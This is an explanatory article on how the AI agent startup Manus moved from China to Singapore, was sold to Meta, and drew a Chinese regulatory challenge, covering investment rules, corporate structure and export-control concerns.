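# Manus's move to Singapore and Beijing's warning to AI startups leaving China

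## The company before the move: Chinese engineers, foreign customers and foreign capital (2022 to March 2025)

Manus is an AI agent, software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on its own, such as researching a company's shares and building a web page presenting the results. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, began in China in 2022, launched Manus in March 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore a few months later. In December 2025 Meta bought the start-up for a reported $2 billion or more. China's government opened a review and, on 27 April 2026, ordered the parties to undo the sale, although Meta is American and Butterfly Effect presented itself as Singaporean. Other Chinese founders had been considering the same route out of China, and many read the order as a warning.

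Much of the dispute depends on where the product came from, so the company's first three years matter more than they would in an ordinary takeover.

### The founders and Monica

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, comes from a small town in Jiangxi province and studied software engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. In 2015 he started Nightingale Technology, which made tools for businesses that reach their customers through WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. ZhenFund, a Chinese venture capital firm, backed him early, and the software company Minglue later bought one of the tools. ChinaTalk's *Manus*, a newsletter profile written just after the launch, describes him as a pragmatist who talks about profit and products and shows little of the national pride or research idealism of DeepSeek's founder.

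Xiao left Minglue in 2022 to start another company. An analysis of the case published by Chambers, which produces legal guides, dates the founding of Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology to April of that year. Feng's March 2025 South China Morning Post article, *Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says*, puts it two months before the release of ChatGPT, or about September. The earlier date may be when the company was registered.

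Chief scientist Ji Yichao, who goes by "Peak", wrote a mobile browser called Mammoth as a teenager. In 2012 he founded Peak Labs with money from ZhenFund and Sequoia Capital China, and in late 2022 he joined Xiao. Zhang Tao joined to run product.

Their first product, Monica, was a browser extension that summarised videos and PDFs, translated, and helped with writing. It ran on other companies' language models. Xiao told an interviewer in January 2024 that he would not consider training his own model unless the business was large enough. He followed the example of Poe, a service that offered several companies' chatbots through one interface. He called Poe a shell around a big model, but told investors that a perfect shell was still a big deal. By mid-2023 Monica offered all the major models. This approach spared a small company the cost of training, but the product depended on suppliers who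 could withdraw.

Chinese investors funded this stage. Jiemian's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen for AI innovation* lists two rounds from ZhenFund in February and August 2023, then a larger one led by Tencent and Sequoia China in November 2024. ChinaTalk places the Tencent and Sequoia round in 2023, but it also mentions new funding at the end of 2024, at a valuation of nearly $100 million, so Jiemian's date seems more likely.

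Between those rounds, in early 2024, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, reportedly tried to buy the company for $30 million. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance wanted to absorb Monica's team and technology into Doubao, its family of AI products. Xiao turned the offer down. Feng traces the story to the Chinese outlet Leiphone, and neither company immediately answered a request for comment, so the only evidence is press reports. If the figure is right, the offer was less than a sixtieth of the price Meta reportedly paid.

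### The launch of Manus

The team began work on Manus in October 2024 and opened it to invited users on 6 March 2025, with a polished English-language video in which Ji presented the product. A user types an instruction in plain language. Manus lists the steps and works through them on a cloud computer, where it browses websites, writes and runs code, and tries to fix errors. It then returns the finished work. In one of the company's examples, a request for an analysis of Tesla's stock produced an interactive dashboard at a public web address.

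Within days, a user had extracted some of the code. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), the code indicated that Manus used Claude Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, with access to 29 tools and an open-source program for controlling a browser. Ji confirmed the basic design. Users interact with an "executor" agent, while separate agents handle planning and knowledge in the background, which limits how much text each must process. Manus ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models that the team had fine-tuned from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

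The company reported that Manus beat OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants. The Decoder cautioned that the company had disclosed too little for outsiders to check the result. Early users disagreed about the product. Fortune (2025) quotes a software developer in Bangalore who had tried hundreds of AI tools and seen nothing like it, but also a Duke University engineering professor who called it "a half-finished product". Others complained of crashes, slow responses and factual mistakes, and Zhang described the current version as still in its infancy. Demand stayed strong despite the criticism, and sellers listed invitation codes at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000), though ChinaTalk doubted that anyone had paid so much.

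Commentators compared Manus with DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that had startled Silicon Valley two months earlier with a cheap and competitive model. The comparison was loose because DeepSeek trained and published its own models, while Butterfly Effect built on other companies' models and released neither code nor a technical paper at launch. The comparison persisted anyway, and Butterfly Effect, a small application maker, came to be counted among China's national successes in AI.

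### Why the customers were abroad

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Beijing requires companies to register the models they offer to the Chinese public. ChinaTalk concluded that the version of Manus that drew attention would be illegal in China because it ran on Claude, and that this was probably why Monica's website appeared to be blocked there.

But Xiao had preferred foreign customers since before Manus. Monica was aimed at consumers overseas because he thought that market was larger and more commercially viable. Its website was available in dozens of languages and did not mention a base in China. In a podcast cited by The Wire China (2026), Xiao estimated that users abroad might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users, and they could pay in dollars. The choice of American models fitted his earlier decision to sell abroad. He urged other Chinese entrepreneurs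 to be more aggressive abroad, and described geopolitics as something founders cannot control and can only take into account.

In March 2025 the company was still pursuing business in China. The Beijing firm ran a domestic version of Monica at a Chinese web address. On 11 March, five days after the launch, Manus announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team. TechNode (2025) reports that the two intended to bring all of Manus's functions to Chinese models and computing platforms, and Alibaba confirmed the collaboration. Manus would have had little reason to announce this if it had already settled on cutting its Chinese ties.

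The people who built Manus were also in China. Most of the researchers and engineers worked in Beijing and Wuhan, and that month the company advertised 20 jobs on a leading Chinese recruitment site, with salaries of up to 560,000 yuan (about $77,000). Feng reports that a National Business Daily reporter who visited the Wuhan office found a notice on the gate with a request not to disturb the developers. Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the early version of Manus to engineers at the Beijing company. That attribution later became central because it gave Chinese officials a reason to treat the technology as Chinese wherever its owner was registered.

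### The offshore holding structure

Chinese start-ups that take foreign money have for two decades followed much the same corporate plan. The parent is an offshore holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, and the business in China sits several steps below it:

Investors and founders → Cayman Islands parent → Hong Kong company → Chinese subsidiary → Chinese operating company

According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, each founder commonly holds the Cayman shares through a personal company in the British Virgin Islands, which avoids a change of registration in China each time new investors join. In industries where China allows foreign ownership, the offshore group can own the operating business. Where China restricts it, as in parts of telecommunications and the internet, the group controls the business through contracts instead. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes how the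 group's Chinese subsidiary signs control agreements with the operating company and with the people who hold its shares on paper. Lawyers call a business controlled in this way a variable interest entity, or VIE. The broader term "red chip" covers any company registered outside mainland China whose business and assets are mainly inside it.

The contract version dates from April 2000, when the web portal Sina raised $68 million on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. China barred foreigners from controlling internet companies, and its stock exchanges would not list a firm without a record of profits. Sina's lawyers therefore devised a structure that kept the licence under Chinese ownership and passed the earnings to a Cayman company. The Wire China (2021) recounts that neither government publicly endorsed the structure or took steps to stop it. Other start-ups copied it, and Silicon Valley venture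 capital firms invested heavily in Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance.

American funds paid for much of China's technology sector because Chinese finance had little to offer young, loss-making companies, and because the Cayman parent gave the funds a familiar kind of company to invest in. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) lists the structure's attractions: a way for dollar investors to cash out, shares with extra votes for founders, stock for employees, and lower taxes. ByteDance, for example, has a Cayman company as its ultimate parent, and Fortune names the American firm General Atlantic among its investors.

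The arrangement made both governments uneasy. In its *Sample Letter to China-Based Companies* (2021), the US Securities and Exchange Commission told such companies to state prominently in their prospectuses that they were Cayman holding companies, not Chinese operating companies. Beijing worried that the contracts got around its limits on foreign ownership. In 2023, well before Manus existed, China introduced filing rules for overseas listings. According to Caixin, these rules treat a company with mostly Chinese business as domestic when it seeks a listing abroad, even if it is registered in another country.

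Butterfly Effect had a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Corporate records that The Wire China examined in 2026 show that it was set up in 2023 and wholly owned by Butterfly Effect Holding in the Cayman Islands. Chambers also finds the Singapore company in public records but declines to make a finding on the Cayman ownership. Manus's privacy policy listed the Singapore company as the provider from the day Manus launched. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

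The Wire China takes the 2023 registration as a sign that the founders were already planning to move. Another possible explanation is that a start-up that sold abroad and hoped for dollar investors had good reason to own an offshore company, whether or not its staff left Wuhan. It is harder to establish how the Beijing firm fitted into the group. In January 2026 The Wire China still found it unclear whether Meta had acquired that firm along with the rest.

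### The two regulators

Two Chinese agencies matter most to a company structured like this. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top economic planning agency, hosts the office that runs the foreign investment security review, which examines foreign investments that may affect national security and can prohibit or reverse them. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers technology export controls, which ban the export of some listed technologies and require a licence for others.

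Roughly, the NDRC reviews foreign investment in China and MOFCOM controls technology exports. The two agencies overlap on Chinese companies' overseas investments, for which each has its own rules. Chambers points out that if the Beijing company contributed capital, shares, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore one, the transfer could have required procedures at both agencies. Regulators could treat such a transfer as an export, an overseas investment, or both, even though a founder might see it as an internal matter.

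### Singapore before Manus

Singapore was already a common base for companies with Chinese founders. TikTok, ByteDance's video app for users outside China, runs its business from Singapore and Los Angeles. Shein, a fast-fashion retailer that began in Nanjing, moved its headquarters to Singapore but continued to buy most of its clothes from factories in southern China.

Rita Liao, who covered Chinese start-ups for the technology site TechCrunch, watched smaller firms attempt something similar. In *How My China Tech Beat Fell Apart*, she dates the change of mood to 2019, when Washington cut the equipment maker Huawei off from American technology and the word "Chinese" became a liability with customers. In late 2020 Beijing began a crackdown on its own technology companies, and funding at home fell sharply too. HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital China, invested about $31 billion in 2021 and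 $4.17 billion in 2023. Founders began asking Liao to delete the word "Chinese" from old articles. One company moved its registration and managers abroad and arranged the sale of its Chinese investors' shares, and its founders changed nationality.

The wider practice is called China-shedding, which means removing a company's Chinese owners, staff, operations and branding to reach foreign capital and customers. The Internet Governance Project (2026) calls it "identity engineering". Critics use the narrower term "Singapore-washing" for moving a Chinese-founded firm's legal home and staff to Singapore so that others no longer treat it as Chinese, implying that the change is cosmetic. An expert quoted in Capacity considered the tactic credible only for companies that "fully cut off their operational ties to China".

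TikTok's parent, ByteDance, had kept important operations in China, and in 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring it to sell TikTok's American business or have the app barred from the US market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, two months before Manus launched. For a start-up with engineers in Wuhan and hopes of American money, the ruling strongly suggested that an office in Singapore and a parent in the Cayman Islands would not be enough for Washington. Few founders had yet had to ask whether Beijing would accept a more complete departure.

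## The move to Singapore: money, staff and Chinese ties (April to November 2025)

In April 2025, a month after Manus launched, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. Benchmark backs relatively few start-ups and was an early investor in eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap. TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (2025), citing The Information, puts the company's valuation at $500 million, about five times the figure reported at the end of 2024. According to the South China Morning Post, the company's earlier Chinese investors, Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund, also took part.

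Other American investors attacked the deal. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that it "makes zero sense", and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund called Benchmark's partners "def assets to China". Sequoia Capital had already separated from its Chinese arm after years of similar criticism, which made Benchmark's decision more conspicuous.

On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the US Treasury had asked Benchmark whether new limits on American investment in Chinese technology covered the deal and, if Benchmark thought they did not, why. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Benchmark and the Treasury declined to comment, and Manus did not respond.

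### The American investment rules

The limits come from the Outbound Investment Security Program, which lawyers often call "reverse CFIUS", after the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States. President Biden ordered the program in August 2023, the Treasury issued the final regulations in October 2024, and the program took effect on 2 January 2025. The regulations bind American investors, not the foreign companies that take their money, so the legal risk in April 2025 fell on Benchmark.

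Under the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), an investment is covered only if the company receiving it counts as Chinese and also works on certain kinds of semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. For AI, the investor's duty depends on what the system is for and how much computing went into training it:

| | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investment barred |
|---|---|---|
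| Purpose of the AI system | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots; some designs with military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses | Military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, as the sole design purpose or the company's intended use |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences |

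The rule also bars investments in companies on certain American blacklists if they do any of the listed work. A deal that only requires notice can go ahead.

An investor who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the deal, possible criminal charges and an order to sell the stake. On the full $75 million, the civil penalty could have reached $150 million. In *U.S. Issues Final Rules Regulating U.S. Outbound Investments* (2024), a note with a later update on Manus, the law firm Clyde & Co suggests that a forced sale at short notice may hurt more than the fine.

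### The argument of Benchmark's lawyers

Several large American law firms had advised Benchmark that the rules did not apply. They argued that Manus was a "wrapper" built around other companies' AI models and did not develop its own. They also concluded that the company was not technically Chinese, because its parent was a Cayman Islands company and its employees worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. A person familiar with the company said it kept its data outside China on cloud servers run by Western companies.

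The text of the Treasury's rule supports the wrapper argument. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include an application that runs on someone else's model, so Manus would qualify. But under the rule, a company "develops" such an application only if it does something like designing or substantially modifying the underlying model, and sending instructions to Claude and acting on the answers does not meet that description.

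But Manus also used versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that the team had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples. The rule exempts fine-tuning "strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use", but Manus sold subscriptions, so its fine-tuning could count as development. Even then, the investor would have to notify the Treasury on computing grounds only if training had used more than 10²³ operations, and the definitions do not make clear whether that total includes Alibaba's original training.

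The case could depend on whether the computing used to train the original model counts towards the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens would need about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, well above the notification threshold. Fine-tuning it on another billion tokens would need about 4 × 10¹⁹, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. Clyde & Co warns that a wrapper could still be caught if "the wrapping uses computing power in excess of the thresholds". If only the start-up's own computing counts, Manus was probably safe.

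Semafor objected more broadly that a company could contribute to AI without a huge training run, because many recent advances had come from better ways of running models. Ji had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and in 2024 he had published open models that tried to reproduce o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The objection is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but the legal thresholds concern uses and training computation, and neither of Ji's projects obviously crosses them.

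The Cayman argument is much weaker. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or principal place of business is in China, regardless of where it is registered or where its data servers are. The principal place of business is where managers direct and coordinate the company's work, and in April the three founders had not yet moved. The rule can also cover an offshore parent that earns or spends more than half its money through Chinese businesses doing the listed work. Clyde & Co notes that the drafters wrote the definitions to include the offshore structures common among Chinese companies.

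Benchmark's position thus depended on the wrapper argument, because Manus's nationality did not matter if it did no listed work. The Internet Governance Project concluded that Manus "apparently" fell within the rules before the investment because it was a Chinese company operating in China, but that analysis leaves out what the company developed. The lawyers' conclusion seems defensible, although the fine-tuned models made it less certain than the word "wrapper" suggests.

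Moving to Singapore could not change how the rule applied to the April round, because the rule depends on what an investor knew when it bought the shares. The move could make the next American investment easier and reduce concern in Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that the review had largely faded as a concern there after the headquarters moved.

Relocation did not remove every legal problem, even for later deals. Chinese citizens count as Chinese persons under the rule wherever they live, unless they hold American citizenship or permanent residence. A company also counts as Chinese if Chinese shareholders, including these citizens, together own at least half its equity. In January 2026, The Wire China found from Singapore registry documents that all the founders were still Chinese citizens. Without the Cayman parent's shareholder list, an outsider cannot tell whether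 the company passed the ownership test after the move.

The rules might also have become stricter, as the Trump administration was considering tighter limits on investment in China in May 2025. Congress later passed the COINS Act. According to the Internet Governance Project, the act replaces fixed ownership thresholds with a broader test of "direction or control", but the law firm Freshfields (2026) found no significant expansion of scope. Founders deciding in mid-2025 could not know how the rules would change, but a company with fewer Chinese ties would be safer under almost any version.

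### The founders and the new headquarters

Xiao, Ji and Zhang moved to Singapore in May, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team* (2025), which relays a report by The Information. It is unclear whether they left before or after the Treasury inquiry became public. The Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, had existed since August 2023, so moving there was already an option before the inquiry, though the inquiry may have hurried the move.

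Until June, the Singapore company used the address of a secretarial firm. The Wire China found that the company then switched to a WeWork office, and that registration papers updated the same month listed a home address in the city for Xiao and an identification number associated with a long-term visa. In mid-June, advertisements for Manus also appeared at Singapore's bus stops and subway stations.

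Zhang confirmed the change on 18 June at SuperAI, a conference in Singapore. "This company right now is headquartered in Singapore," he told the audience, according to the South China Morning Post, as quoted in Malay Mail (2025). He said the company also had offices in Tokyo and California. SuperAI's page *The Future of General AI Agents* (2025) lists him as Tao Cheung, and KrASIA's *Inside China's AI rise* reports that he used that surname on stage. Cheung is another pronunciation of the same Chinese character. The spelling is a small detail, but it fits the wider effort to present Manus as an international company.

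The new headquarters most directly addressed the investment rules, because managers now ran the business from outside China. It also gave American suppliers and foreign customers a Singapore company with managers to deal with, when before it had been little more than a registration. But most of the workforce was still in China when Zhang spoke.

The founders avoided close ties with Chinese officials. In May Xiao denied rumours that Wuhan's city government might invest. The Wall Street Journal later reported that several local governments had offered money and that the founders declined because they expected such ties to attract scrutiny in the West. According to The Wire China, the company also turned down requests for meetings.

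A small government stake would not by itself have made Manus Chinese under the American rule, which requires either control or 50% ownership. The refusals make more sense as reassurance to investors and customers who might distrust any connection with the state. But Manus had already received public support from Chinese state media and Wuhan's government, which had praised it as "the next DeepSeek". Some Chinese commentators later accused the company of running away from its home market.

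### What happened to the 120 employees

The company told its Chinese staff about the cuts on Monday 7 July. San Yan Pro's *Manus cleared Weibo, official website shows 'unavailable in your area'* (2025), citing the Chinese outlet Blue Whale News, reports that managers attributed the cuts to "adjustments to the company's structure". The article also describes the process as rushed for employees.

The next day, TMTPost reported that more than 40 core technical employees had moved to Singapore, that about 120 people worked for the company in China, and that those who were not transferring would receive severance pay of between "N+3" and "2N". In Chinese employment practice, N is roughly one month's pay for each year of service. An employee with three years of service would get six months' pay under either formula, while someone with one year would get four months' pay under N+3 and two under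 2N.

Accounts disagree about whether the 40 employees stayed in China or moved to Singapore. Yan (2026) writes in *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* that the company reduced its team in China from 120 to 40, which would mean that the 40 stayed. But in July 2025, San Yan Pro and City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025), like TMTPost, reported that more than 40 technical employees transferred to Singapore and that the rest lost, or were about to lose, their jobs. A former employee told a Chinese news site that Manus was unlikely to keep any office or business team in China.

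Reports from the following weeks also fit a transfer. The Decoder wrote in July that several dozen employees had remained in China until the previous week and that many had since left. In August the Financial Times found the Chinese offices empty, which would be unlikely if 40 engineers had stayed. The best reading is that about 40 people moved and up to 80 lost their jobs, although the company published no breakdown and several of the July reports depend on the same few sources. TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025) was more cautious and referred only to layoffs of part of the workforce.

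Moving the engineers abroad shifted spending and day-to-day development out of China, which mattered under the investment rules. It also helped the company answer the charge of Singapore-washing, although the engineers had first built Manus in China. By December the company counted 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and Silicon Valley.

### Leaving the Chinese internet

Within days of the layoffs, by 11 July, Manus had cleared its accounts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to X, and on the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu. It had also removed its March announcement of the partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team. Asia Business Daily's *'Second DeepSeek' Manus Halts Service Development in China* cites a Hong Kong newspaper's report of 13 July that the company had deleted its WeChat account too. Manus's accounts abroad stayed active.

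When TMTPost published its report on 8 July, a notice on Manus's website still described the Chinese version as under development. Three days later the notice was gone, and visitors in mainland China saw a message that Manus was not available in their region. Employees told Chinese reporters that the Qwen project would not continue.

San Yan Pro found this puzzling. Even if American suppliers would not let Manus serve Chinese users, the company could still have offered those users a version built on Qwen, as it had promised in March.

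A Qwen version would probably have solved the company's problem of model access inside China but worsened its other problems. It would have required Chinese staff and computing, produced Chinese revenue and kept the company under Chinese AI regulation. The Internet Governance Project lists shutting down all Chinese operations and blocking Chinese internet addresses as part of what it calls the "more extreme playbook" for satisfying Washington. Blocking mainland users also complied with Anthropic's regional limits on Claude.

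The withdrawal was still incomplete. Monica.cn, the Chinese version of the company's first product, remained online in January 2026.

### Why the company left

On 8 July the company told the Chinese outlet The Paper that it had adjusted some teams to improve efficiency and would concentrate on its core business, as Xu (2025) reports in *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push*. Efficiency may explain the changes to some jobs, but it does not explain why the company deleted its social media accounts and blocked access from China.

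In a post on 10 July, Xiao wrote that a global business faces "many troubles that do not come from the business itself", according to a translation published by San Yan Pro. He thought they were worth facing if the team could show that founders born in China could succeed with a global product. He named neither government. Elsewhere, the company spoke of its international "DNA" and its wish to use American models, according to the Internet Governance Project.

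Outside accounts gave four main reasons: investment rules, chips, American models and foreign customers' distrust. The evidence for them is uneven.

Investment is the best-supported reason for the move, and people on both sides of the dispute have cited it. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor who advises MOFCOM, wrote in January 2026 that the company's gradual separation from China was "undoubtedly driven by U.S. regulations restricting investment in China", and that he had not expected the rules to have such an effect. Chris McGuire, who helped design the rules as a national security official under Biden, told The Wire China that American restrictions were partly meant to make talented people and companies "defect to our side".

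The timing also supports them. The founders moved a month after taking Benchmark's money, and most of the staff changes followed within three months. The Internet Governance Project credits Benchmark's "guidance" but cites no agreement that required the move. Lin, in *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?*, points to future fundraising instead, because a Chinese headquarters could discourage new investors or the institutions whose money venture funds manage.

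Chip shortages are a less convincing explanation for the move. A source close to Manus told TMTPost that trouble getting advanced Nvidia chips had slowed its work, and two Singapore publications reported that Manus's head of research called American export controls a critical factor. But Anthropic ran Claude on its own suppliers' computers, and Manus already used Western cloud services outside China. Manus did need computing power to fine-tune and run the Qwen models, so the shortage may have been real, but the company needed far fewer chips than one training large models from scratch.

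Ji made a similar point about the company's methods. On 19 July, during the withdrawal, he published a technical essay on context engineering, the practice of choosing and arranging the information that an existing model receives at each step. TechNode's *Manus explains China exit and global shift, highlights open-source agent approach* (2025) summarises his advice. Developers should keep the list of available tools stable and let the agent store its notes in files. They should also reuse the calculations a model has already made on earlier text, which makes each further step cheaper. Ji recalled that GPT-3 and Flan-T5 had overtaken the models he trained at Peak Labs.

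The essay gave engineers a practical reason for not training a large model. It also happened to support what Benchmark's lawyers had argued in the spring.

Access to American models was a more serious concern than chips because Manus ran mainly on Claude. Shen Meng, an analyst at Xiang Song Capital, told TMTPost that companies making agents were more exposed to restrictions than companies making models, since agents depend on several outside suppliers. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred sales to companies controlled through their ownership from places such as China, wherever they operated. The ban included any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters there.

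McGuire argued that Manus's core product "would have disappeared" if the company had remained Chinese. That may be right, but Anthropic changed its terms two months after the layoffs, so the change cannot have caused them. At most, the founders correctly guessed that suppliers would become stricter. Anthropic continued to supply Manus, and The Wire China took this as a sign that American companies had accepted Manus's new identity.

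Customers' distrust is harder to measure. Lin writes that the label "Chinese AI company" could complicate partnerships in the United States and Europe, and The Decoder also describes Chinese connections as a growing liability in the American market. Xiao had wanted foreign customers since Monica, so removing an obstacle to those sales fit his earlier strategy. Zhang's *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (2025) reports that in August Ji put the company's revenue run rate, a projection of yearly income from current sales, at $90 million. Sales therefore continued through the upheaval, but the figure doesn't measure how many customers cared where the company was.

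### What remained in China

The group's Chinese companies did not vanish with its offices. Their names are easy to confuse:

| Company | Place of registration | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Effect Holding | Cayman Islands | Parent of the Singapore company |
| Butterfly Effect Pte | Singapore | Provider of Manus and, from mid-2025, the headquarters |
| Butterfly Effect Limited | Hong Kong | Parent of Red Butterfly, according to TMTPost |
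| Beijing Red Butterfly Technology | Beijing | Research centre |
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology | Beijing | Xiao's original company and developer of Monica.cn |

Xu describes Red Butterfly as the "technical backbone for Manus" and says the Singapore-registered group owned all of it. In January 2026 Xiao was still the second-largest shareholder of the other Beijing company and its legal representative, the person who acts for a company under Chinese law.

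The Wire China's company data indicate that Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology had not been dissolved. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) states that the original Chinese entity had been dissolved as part of a complete restructuring, but The Wire China's data are better evidence, at least for this company, because they come from a direct check of its status. A company can close an office and dismiss its staff and still legally exist.

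Manus also remained tied to China through its shareholders. Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund still held shares when it moved its staff. By contrast, HeyGen, a video-generation company that moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, had asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American backers.

Zhan Kai, a partner at the law firm Yuanda, said Manus could have technology of its own even without a foundation model, including its methods for planning tasks, using tools and retaining information. According to a digest published with Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), he thought some of this technology might be on China's list of restricted exports and that moving the code to Singapore could bring in regulators. Yan mentions allegations that the company transferred intellectual property without the necessary approvals. Neither source identifies a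 file, licence or transfer date.

It helped Manus in Washington to say that other companies had made the important technology, but that argument might not be enough in Beijing. China's export list can cover technology that falls well short of a large model, so Manus's own additions could be subject to export controls.

Few people seem to have worried in 2025 about how China would react. According to Yan, the move did not alarm Beijing at first because Chinese start-ups often used offshore structures, usually while keeping their engineers on the mainland. The journalist who broke the story of the Treasury inquiry recalled in Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026) that he had thought "the biggest issue was US scrutiny".

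## The sale to Meta and the first Chinese inquiries (December 2025 to March 2026)

On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. The two companies first made contact in October or November and settled the deal by mid-December, according to a digest published with Caixin's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the agreement took about ten days to reach. The deal also closed in December, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a client note from the law firm O'Melveny. Meta therefore already owned the company when China's government first commented on the purchase, on 8 January.

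### The price and the terms

Neither company disclosed the price. The Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). A source quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta to buy Chinese founded startup Manus to boost advanced AI* (2025) put it between $2 billion and $3 billion, and Chambers cites an Axios estimate of about $2.5 billion.

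On 17 December, Manus had reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. It put its total run rate, which presumably included other income, at $125 million. At the reported prices, Meta paid 16 to 24 times that run rate.

The price was also four to six times the company's $500 million valuation in April. If that valuation included the new money, the April investors had bought 15% of the company for $75 million. If the company issued no more shares after that, their stake would have been worth $300 million eight months later at a price of $2 billion.

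Meta may not have paid much of a premium, though. According to Caixin's digest, an investor in Manus called the price "neither too high nor too low" against a valuation of about $2 billion before the deal. Anna Fang of ZhenFund said Manus had grown by 20% to 30% a month since a product update in October. That is hard to reconcile with the company's own figures. Two months at 20% would have raised sales by 44%, but the run rate rose only 39% between August and December, from $90 million to $125 million. Either sales were flat or falling before the update, or Fang was describing something other than revenue.

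A Meta spokesperson said on 30 December that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" after the transaction, and that Manus would discontinue its services and operations in China. To end Chinese ownership, Meta had to buy out Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Tencent and HongShan had received their money by April.

The second promise is slightly puzzling because Manus had blocked Chinese users and emptied its Chinese offices the previous summer. It presumably covered remnants such as Monica.cn and the companies still registered in Beijing. Manus told its customers that it would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions, and Xiao said the sale would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made".

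Both undertakings addressed American worries about Chinese influence. But they gave anyone in Beijing who feared losing the technology more reason for concern, because they removed Manus's last Chinese shareholders and ended its remaining business in China.

### Why founders took the sale as a template

In Trivium China's podcast *Financial Regulators Start 2026 with a Bang* (2026), Linghao Bao, who covers AI and chips for the advisory firm, said people in China's technology industry applauded the deal as a "home run". Chinese AI start-ups with global ambitions had celebrated it as a "blueprint", according to a Bloomberg article republished by News Times (2026).

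The attraction is easy to see. Manus's founders had hired engineers at Chinese salaries, sold to foreigners in dollars and taken American venture capital. They then moved, and sold the company less than ten months after launching its main product. According to Bao, Xiao estimated that foreign customers would pay five times as much for software and, because a dollar was worth about seven yuan, reckoned that the market abroad was 35 times as large. The multiplication is valid only if a subscription priced at 20 dollars abroad would cost 20 yuan in China, but Bao thinks the general point is right and that weak demand at home is the deeper reason companies like Manus leave.

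The sale also gave venture investors cash at a time when money for Chinese start-ups was scarce. It seemed to show that a start-up with Chinese founders could satisfy Washington if it left China thoroughly enough. Bao adds that a complete departure makes sense mainly for founders who hope a large American company will buy them out. Others can keep their engineers in China and still sell abroad. Leaving completely therefore suited a fairly small group, though it included some of the country's most promising AI companies.

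### The objection in China

eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials feared founders were "selling young crops" to foreign rivals, meaning selling a harvest before it is ripe. The Chambers analysis, written by a Chinese disputes lawyer, explains the complaint in more detail. A team uses China's data, inexpensive engineers, infrastructure and cheap electricity to build a successful product, then moves its legal home abroad and sells to a large American company, which may want the product or may only want to remove a competitor.

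Marina Zhang (2026), who studies innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, describes a related idea, the nationality of technology, which holds that a technology belongs to the place where people wrote its code and trained its algorithms, wherever the holding company is based. She thinks regulators might treat Manus's context engineering as a core asset.

Parts of this complaint apply poorly to Manus. Manus ran mainly on Claude, used Western cloud services and served customers abroad, so Chinese data and electricity contributed little. Ji had also published much of the company's context engineering in his July essay. The complaint is strongest about the engineers, because they did build the product in Beijing and Wuhan.

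Beijing probably cared more about the precedent than about Manus's product. Bao guessed that officials feared investors would tell other start-ups to follow Manus's example, and asked what would happen if the next company were DeepSeek. MERICS's *China Essentials* (2026), a briefing from a German institute that studies China, similarly describes concern about a larger exodus of engineers and technology.

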